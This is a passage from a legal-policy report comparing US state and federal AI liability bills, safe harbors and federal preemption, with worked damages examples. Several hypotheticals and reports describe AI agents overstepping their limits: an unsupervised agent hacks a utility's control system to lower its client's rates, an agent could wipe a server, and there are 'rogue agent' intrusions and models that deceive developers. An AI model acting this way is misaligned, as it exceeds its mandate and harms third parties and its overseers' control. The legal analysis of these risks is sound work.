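Liability under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would also not be fully strict, because a developer could avoid it by proving that its model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. If an AI agent running a warehouse's heating caused a fire that spread next door, the neighbor would not have to show that the developer was careless. But the developer would win if it proved that the agent had run the heating as carefully as a human building manager should. This defense would become harder to apply if few humans still did the job.

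H 5224 contains another defense for a "capabilities failure", which seems to mean that the model was not good enough at its task. But a developer could not defend itself by arguing that AI systems have no mental states. Barring this argument would help victims of wrongs such as fraud.

In March 2025, a committee recommended holding the Senate version for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). In Rhode Island, this recommendation often ends a bill's progress. Carson and three colleagues tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The trade group TechNet (2026) told legislators that the new bill would make the state a national outlier and that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents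 more than 6,000 businesses, also opposed the bill.

A similar bill in New York would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to non-users. It was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). Munis notes that Weil has worked with legislators in both states.

### A model bill for strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for any state to adopt. Most legislatures had finished their sessions by then, so 2027 will be their first real opportunity to consider them.

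Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid

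The deaths and injuries, like property damage, can add up over any 12 months across all of a developer's models, so they do not have to come from one event. Ten deaths a month from bad medical advice, in ten different towns, would count as a catastrophe within a year. A family suing over one of these deaths would presumably have to prove that the developer's models had caused at least 99 others. That would be nearly impossible for a family suing alone but easier in a large coordinated proceeding.

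This goes well beyond the disasters that usually justify strict liability. A chatbot that answers millions of medical questions might contribute to 100 deaths in a year and prevent thousands. The bill makes no allowance for lives saved, so Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability discourages valuable services would apply fully. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the definition to single events, as the state frontier laws do.

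The ARCH Act applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. It also covers anyone who controls such a company through day-to-day authority over its models. This could make a parent company pay, which is one of Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof companies, but a parent that stays out of daily decisions would not be covered. The bill's wording might also make a chief executive who personally directs model releases liable without fault.

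If one developer builds a model and another improves it, a victim could collect full damages from either. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Customers, resellers, cloud companies, end users and universities would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified copies. If it released the weights in January 2027 and terrorists used a modified copy to cause such a catastrophe in 2031, it would have to pay. Its liability for an attack in 2033 is less clear, because the five-year clause suggests that liability has ended, but the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model and has no time limit. The clause also does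 not address missing logs, so the victims might be unable to prove which model the terrorists had used.

The bill would let victims sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injuries, and developers could not force them into arbitration. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to burden smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model.

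The bill's clause on contracts has a serious flaw because its wording covers liability insurance. It voids any agreement that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for liability under the bill, which is what an insurance policy does. A court would probably try to read the clause more narrowly, but insurers already reluctant to cover AI would have another reason to refuse. Legislators could fix this by exempting insurance, and they might also want to require it, since the bill does nothing to ensure that developers can pay damages.

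### A model bill that treats AI models as products

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product, even if the developer supplied it as an online service, and would treat a harmful output as part of that product. A judge could then no longer dismiss a product liability claim on the ground that software is a service. The developer could still raise a defense under the First Amendment, which a state statute cannot override.

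The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify as such an alteration, nor would changes that the developer should have known a release would make possible. A company that published weights knowing that people could easily remove the safeguards would therefore remain responsible for the altered model.

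Courts would still use the ordinary tests for defects, but the bill tells them what to consider:

| Subject | Examples of what a court would consider |
|---|---|
| Human control | Whether people could understand what the model was doing and stop it in time |
| Safety and security | Protection of the weights, resistance to misuse, and monitoring after release |
| Testing | Whether testers had enough independence, expertise, time and access |
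| Warnings | Whether customers and users learned of known risks |

A stop button would not protect a developer from liability if an agent could wipe a server before anyone had time to press it. These factors address Ramakrishnan's worry that a jury in a product liability case will overlook testing and supervision. They also make product liability more like negligence, because many of them concern the company's conduct.

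Developers would have to keep records of testing, incidents and model behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. This would help victims who can't otherwise see how a company made its decisions, and it would discourage developers from keeping poor records.

The bill covers many more companies than its sponsor suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes the bill as applying to the few companies that train models with 10^26 operations, and not to startups. But under the bill's text, a company also qualifies if it controls a frontier model, defined as any general-purpose model that could cause a death if it ran without meaningful human control. A startup with a much smaller model could therefore qualify. Businesses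 that use or distribute a defective model could also be liable if their own acts helped cause the harm.

The bill probably would not cover harm from stolen weights or an internal test. It treats a model as a product for all purposes of state product law, but keeps the usual requirement that someone has sold or distributed the model.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Some proposals would limit developers' liability instead. In April 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that governments license private organizations to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

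A California bill, SB 813, offered a similar exchange on more generous terms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the original version. The state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and certification would be a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defense would protect developers even when nobody had misused the model, and would also protect businesses that used it. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

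The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also pointed out that if a certified companion chatbot encouraged suicide, the victim's family could not use the right to sue in SB 243, then a pending bill.

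Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could set better standards. A safe harbor might also let a certified developer look hard for dangers in its model with less fear of creating evidence that would look bad to a jury.

Opponents answered that courts can already take good standards into account. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, told the committee that a company could cite its compliance to show it had taken reasonable care, but that victims should not lose their claims if the standards were inadequate. The committee worried that certifiers would compete for business by lowering their standards, and warned that developers would do the minimum needed to stay certified.

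The earlier example of a $10 billion harm illustrates that last concern. Suppose the certifier requires the $40 million precaution, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.2%. The developer then discovers that spending another $5 million a year would halve the remaining risk and prevent $10 million in expected harm. A strictly liable developer that could pay for the full harm would spend the money, but a developer certified under the original SB 813 would have no legal reason to, unless the certifier changed its rules.

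Voluntary certification also gives the weakest incentive to companies that liability already fails to deter. A developer that can pay only $1 billion faces expected damages of $10 million a year if it takes no precautions. Protection from suits is worth about that much to it each year, plus any savings on lawyers, so it would not spend $40 million on the precaution to get that protection. A rich developer might, but liability already gave it good reason to take the precaution. Offering protection from suits in return for certification makes most sense where courts often misjudge reasonable care and a certifier would do better. But if a certifier can identify the right precautions, a legislature could require them and let victims keep their claims.

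### What became of SB 813

In April 2025 SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with contrary evidence. This would have protected developers much less, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to offer evidence of carelessness anyway.

By January 2026 McNerney had rewritten the bill around a state commission on AI standards. The main provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer included any protection from lawsuits. TechNet complained that the new version lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, because certification no longer gave developers much besides a good reputation.

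Newsom signed a still narrower bill on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for recognizing expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

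A court would probably have considered such an audit relevant even without the new law. The provision refers only to performing an audit, not to passing it, so a developer might cite an audit to a jury in its favor even if the audit went badly. The plaintiff's lawyers would then have good reason to ask for the results.

Fathom's idea has spread to other states, also without strong protection from liability. Fathom reports that Virginia's governor signed a law ordering a study of independent verification, and that Connecticut's legislators approved a pilot program under the state's consumer protection department. The Connecticut business group CBIA objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot offers no true safe harbor and that state officials cannot consider evidence of verification when they bring an enforcement action. Verification might therefore not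 help a company in a case brought by the attorney general.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from suits over critical harms without requiring certification. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, publish a transparency report and avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly.

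The Illinois General Assembly bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a model helped to kill or injure 99 people, the victims could bring an ordinary negligence suit, but if there were 100 victims, the developer could owe them nothing. The ARCH Act uses a similar threshold to expand liability, making a developer liable without fault once 100 people have died.

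The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a high-level summary of the developer's tests and safeguards, and no outsider would have checked it. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions such federal testing agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

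OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Munis also quotes two law professors who criticized it: Anat Lior of Drexel University, who said plaintiffs would find it very hard to prove intent, and Weil, who called the bill "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered it a candidate for the worst state AI bill ever.

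The Illinois bill would have treated a developer that met another state's similar standards as compliant, and it would have stopped applying if Congress or a federal agency adopted overlapping rules. Its defenders had a reasonable point about uniformity, but legislators could have promoted uniformity and deferred to federal rules without taking away victims' claims.

In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help coordinate state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for approval. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just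 Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

This explanation is hard to accept. The bill made publishing a protocol and a report a condition of protection from liability, not a general duty, so without the safe harbor it would have required almost nothing. Transformer reports that Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the change had practical consequences, because OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the audit bill that became law.

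The full Senate has not voted on SB 3444. On May 22 senators sent it back to the Assignments Committee, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) records. Bills that miss their deadlines usually go to that committee and advance no further, though this one could formally be revived until the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

### A $2 billion cyberattack under three rules

The bills' effects are easiest to compare in a single case. Suppose a trucking company in Illinois asks an AI agent to cut its electricity costs and lets the agent work unsupervised. The agent breaks into the local utility's control system to change the company's rate, wrecking $1.2 billion of equipment and causing a blackout. Other businesses lose $800 million in sales during the blackout, but nobody is hurt. The developer of the underlying model has published the documents that SB 3444 would have required and followed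 its protocol.

The table shows what the developer would owe, leaving aside penalties to the state.

| Developer's conduct | Ordinary negligence | ARCH Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | Nothing | $1.2 billion to $2 billion | Nothing |
| Was careless | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion to $2 billion | Nothing |
| Was reckless | $1.2 billion, perhaps plus punitive damages | $1.2 billion to $2 billion, perhaps plus punitive damages | $1.2 billion, perhaps plus punitive damages |

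In a negligence suit, the utility could recover the cost of its equipment if it proved that the developer's carelessness caused the damage. The other businesses would probably recover nothing, because the Illinois Supreme Court, like California's, has refused to let businesses sue in negligence for purely economic losses. The ARCH Act would make the developer pay for "all catastrophic harm" but does not specify whether that includes lost sales, so a court would have to decide whether the developer must pay the other $800 million.

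Under SB 3444, the utility, its insurers and probably its customers would pay for the equipment even if the developer had been careless. The utility could still sue the trucking company, because the bill protected only developers, but a trucking company is unlikely to have $1.2 billion. The bill would also weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. If a $10 million precaution would have cut the yearly chance of this attack from 2% to 1%, it would have prevented $12 million a year in expected damage to equipment alone. A solvent developer would have a reason to take that precaution under either of the other rules. Under SB 3444, it would have a reason only if a court might find the omission reckless. Recklessness generally requires awareness of the risk, so a developer could reduce its liability by investigating the risk less closely.

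SB 3444 would have given developers more protection when their models attacked a power grid on their own than when a criminal directed them. The bill covered cyberattacks only when no person meaningfully intervened. If a criminal gang had directed the agent at every step, the bill would not have applied, and the utility could have sued the developer for ordinary negligence.

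## Lobbying, elections and federal attempts to override state law

SB 3444 and the ARCH Act may never become law, but a bill can affect developers before anyone votes on it. Companies lobby over its wording, decide whether to endorse it and pay for campaigns against its supporters. Several of the largest have also asked the federal government to stop states from passing such bills.

### How a pending bill presses on developers

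A developer may endorse a mild bill to avoid the risk of a stricter one. Suppose the strict bill would cost a developer $200 million a year and has a 30% chance of passing, while the milder one would cost $20 million a year. If endorsing the milder bill would end the campaign for the strict one, the developer would endorse it, because $20 million is less than the strict bill's expected cost of $60 million. If the strict bill had only a 5% chance of passing, its expected cost would be $10 million, and the developer would do better to oppose both. A sponsor can therefore benefit from a strict bill that will probably fail, as long as developers think it has a real chance of passing.

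Complying with the milder bill costs even less for a company that already does what it requires, and the bill may burden rivals that don't. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other labs already followed.

A few large states can set national practice because it is impractical for a developer to run a separate safety program for each state. Once a developer has written a framework for California, meeting the same requirement in another state takes little extra work. Developers therefore have a reason to ask other states to copy California, which can lead some states to adopt stricter rules than they otherwise would and others to adopt weaker ones.

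The prospect of a federal override weakens this pressure. If the developer in the example thinks Congress has an even chance of overriding whatever the state passes, the strict bill's expected cost falls to $30 million and the milder one's to $10 million. Endorsing the milder bill then saves $20 million instead of $40 million. The developer therefore has less reason to bargain with the state and more reason to lobby Congress.

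### The record on three state laws

The history of SB 53 fits this account fairly well. The legislature had passed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, and could send him another strict bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after legislators had dropped the audits and cut the penalties. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August it had suggested to Newsom that California treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law applies a version of this idea only to incident reporting. OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. Meta called the law a positive step.

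Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, but they left most of the public opposition to SB 53 to trade groups. A company that does this can praise a law its own trade group fought, so a list of endorsements can make the industry seem more supportive than it is.

In New York, Anthropic's Jack Clark criticized the strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favor of the act after Governor Hochul had removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases and moved it closer to California's law. Their support is weaker evidence of bargaining because it came after she had made the deal.

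Illinois legislators added an audit requirement to SB 315 instead of removing one, and OpenAI and Anthropic still endorsed the bill. But OpenAI did so soon after critics attacked it for supporting SB 3444, so embarrassment may explain its endorsement better than fear of a stricter bill does. None of the three laws contains a general duty of care or lets victims sue over safety failures, so the endorsements are little evidence of whether developers would accept either.

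New York copied much of California's law, and members of Congress then borrowed from both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that a federal draft released in June 2026 closely follows three state laws, including their threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Campaign money

Developers and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants one national policy for AI instead of separate state laws. That November it announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Hochul announced her deal on the act a month later.

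Meta committed $65 million to its own committees for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta's commitment is 65 times the $1 million maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Companies that spend this much on state elections presumably worry more about future bills than about existing laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer judged afterwards that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI had not seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. When an election swings strongly toward one party, a group's success depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed, so the results don't prove that voters punish opponents of AI laws. They still make the industry's money less frightening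 to a legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict bill in 2027.

### California's bills of December 2026

On December 7, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Both bills are partly a response to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, is sponsoring both with the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

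AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally. The state would assign evaluators to oversee large frontier developers, whereas in Illinois each developer will hire its own auditor. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections. Its strongest provision would let the California Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release by emergency order.

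A suspension could cost a developer far more than the fines in the existing laws. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose about $380 million if an order stopped all its sales for two weeks. That risk would give developers a strong reason to satisfy the evaluators early, and an equally clear reason to challenge an order in court. The agency would need good technical evidence to defend one.

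SB 27 would regulate how much frontier research a company does, which negligence law mostly doesn't restrict. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources among risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. A state agency could limit the computing used for frontier research, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

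These reports could also become evidence in lawsuits. If one company devoted 2% of its computing to reducing risk and its rivals devoted 10%, a plaintiff's lawyer would surely show the jury both numbers. But computing is a crude measure of safety work. Isolating a test from the internet uses almost no computing, and a company could raise its percentage by reclassifying research it would have done anyway.

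Hearings on both bills can begin in January at the earliest, because California's constitution normally prevents legislators from acting on a bill until 30 days after its introduction. Newsom's term also ends in January, so the next governor will decide whether to sign them. Newsweek quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project as saying that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, and the sponsors would need a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause for either bill to take effect sooner.

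### The executive order and the Colorado suit

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, when a budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force within a month to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of those laws within three months. The order also threatened some states' federal broadband money.

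An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the order does not address liability for harm caused by AI products. Ordinary tort suits therefore continue as before.

In March 2026, the White House made legislative recommendations that were more threatening to plaintiffs, asking Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress passed such a law and courts treated damages as a penalty, the law could end suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting. It would probably not affect the Raines' suit, since they do not accuse a third party of a crime.

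In 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. xAI relied largely on free speech, while the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and striking it down on either ground would leave tort law, including negligence claims, intact. The equal protection argument would also be of little use against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. A free-speech ruling could matter more, because developers might use it to resist publishing safety frameworks.

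### The Great American AI Act

Only Congress can displace a whole category of state laws. In June 2026, two of its members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would do so for three years. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, one supporter warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China catch up.

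The draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development means what a developer does, or directs others to do, before deployment. The draft would leave in place laws of general application and common-law claims such as product liability, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. This wording would affect most of the claims and laws discussed so far roughly as follows.

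| Claim or law | Probable result under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability suits, such as the Raines' | Survive as common-law remedies |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance suit against OpenAI | Survives, because those laws apply to every business |
| SB 243's right to sue over companion chatbots | Mostly survives, because it concerns chatbots already in use |
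| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Displaced, with similar federal duties in their place |
| AB 1 and SB 27 | Mostly displaced, because they regulate training and research |
| The ARCH Act's strict liability | Uncertain; a statute aimed at frontier development is not common law |

Laws that cover both development and use are the hardest to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. A developer could call this a rule about development, while the state could call it a rule about the finished product.

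Even a law that expressly preserves tort suits does not protect all of them. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a woman hurt in a car without a driver's airbag sued the manufacturer. Congress had provided that meeting federal safety standards did not excuse carmakers from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still rejected her claim. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and her suit would have penalized one of those choices. If a federal agency deliberately let developers choose among several ways of containing a test, OpenAI could make the same argument against a plaintiff who said it should have chosen another.

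The draft would strengthen enforcement by allowing penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued and by letting a court order developers to comply. The developer in the earlier example that skipped a promised $40 million precaution for a year would risk a penalty of up to $365 million, compared with probably $1 million under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may be less stringent than the state ones, because the states do not clearly cap the total for a single day. This difference would matter only if a court counted many violations on the same day.

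The draft also drops the state laws' requirement that a loss of control injure someone to be reportable, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify. However, it omits the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers.

Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. The federal act would impose similar duties, so a plaintiff who could no longer cite a violation of SB 53 could often cite a violation of the federal act instead. The main federal duties and the bar on state laws would expire after three years, and state laws that had not been repealed could then take effect again.

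Few groups were satisfied with the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On June 16 more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also lists labor groups as opponents but calls the draft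 the best chance yet for significant federal action.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's main safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. According to a press release reposted by Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of consultation, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge moved from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

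*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text published by Lori Trahan's office, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and normally cover modified versions of the model. AB 1 would give California a similar power. Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers its own draft bill, which would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

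The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to stop victims from suing developers, because the June draft preserved tort suits and the sponsors then narrowed its preemption. But it would stop most victims from suing auditors. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a developer's security, thieves steal a model, and attackers use it to kill 60 people. The families could sue the auditor only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. They could not begin discovery against the auditor until a judge had considered any motion to dismiss.

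A reasonable argument for this immunity is that a small auditing firm could never pay the damages from a catastrophe and might refuse the work without immunity. But the immunity also removes a financial reason to audit carefully. The government could revoke a careless auditor's license, and a family suing the developer could presumably still ask for the auditor's records, which the auditor would have to keep for at least five years.

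LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senators have discussed a bill closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks among the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators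 considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

The senators have not published a text, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether their proposal would still allow ordinary tort suits. That could depend on whether it uses the word "requirements". In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had burst during surgery. A federal statute barred states from imposing safety "requirements" that differed from the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held that state "requirements" included the duties enforced in tort suits. Regulators had approved the catheter before its sale, so the patient lost. If Congress combined federal review of models with a ban on different state "requirements", developers could argue that a model the government had allowed onto the market was protected from tort suits in the same way.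 A clause preserving common-law remedies would answer most of that argument.

A federal duty of care could also help victims. If Congress left tort law alone, a plaintiff could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence, which would be better evidence than a breach of a framework the developer wrote for itself.

On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks on AI safety were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

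### The White House Accord

On the same day, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

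The accord does not displace any state law or tort claim, because a company's promise to the president is not a federal statute. It may help plaintiffs in negligence suits, because a practice that six leading companies have publicly adopted looks like an industry custom. A state attorney general might also bring a deception claim against a company that advertised its compliance and then neglected its promises.

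Developers could cite the accord to oppose new state laws, arguing that auditors are already at work. The accord's audits would come a year before the first ones under Illinois's law. But Illinois can penalize a developer that skips a required audit, while the accord is voluntary and carries no such penalty.

### Federal bills that would add liability

Some members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*,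 Adam Billen of Encode AI argues that protecting social media companies through Section 230 was a mistake Congress should not repeat.

Under the act, as Leake & Andersson describe it, a victim could sue over a defective design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product. The victim could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim. A plaintiff who showed that the design was "manifestly unreasonable" would not have to propose a safer one, though the act does not define that phrase. If an accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and other causes did not fully explain it, the jury could infer a defect without proof of exactly what had gone wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference for negligence claims.

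Developers would have to overcome a presumption in favor of users under 18 to argue that a danger was too obvious to need a warning. That would help families like the Raines, although the act might not apply to deaths that occurred before it became law.

Under the act, a business that used an AI system could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would help victims, but it would put the cost on a company that probably knew much less about the model. The business could seek reimbursement from the developer, though this would be worth little if the developer were bankrupt.

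The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where they conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection. The bill has not left the Judiciary Committee. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar liability provisions and a repeal of Section 230 in a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), that draft would displace some state AI laws but preserve generally applicable law, including the common law.

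The intrusions of 2026 prompted two narrower proposals. On October 1, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Supporters argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The existing federal hacking statute requires intent, so a bill that dropped this requirement for civil suits would give a company like Hugging Face the claim it now lacks. Dropping it for criminal charges would be much harder to justify, because an engineer could then be prosecuted for an honest mistake.

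A week later Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Those third parties would include people and companies that never used the agent, who often have no remedy under negligence law if they have lost only money. Trahan's two proposals could work together, with the FRONTIER Act giving developers a single set of safety rules and the CLAIM Act making them pay more often when those rules failed to prevent harm.

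### After the elections

Democrats will take control of Congress on January 3, 2027, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan plan as the basis for legislation. The Commerce Committee's leading Democrat presented a framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

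All pending federal bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new Democratic sponsor, because Durbin is retiring.

Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but Trump would still have to sign it. He wants to limit state regulation, while many Democrats oppose preemption. An obvious compromise would be a federal duty of care with real penalties in exchange for a temporary bar on state frontier laws, which is roughly what the Senate negotiators were discussing. For people harmed by AI, the most important question would be whether the deal preserved common-law claims as clearly as the June draft did.

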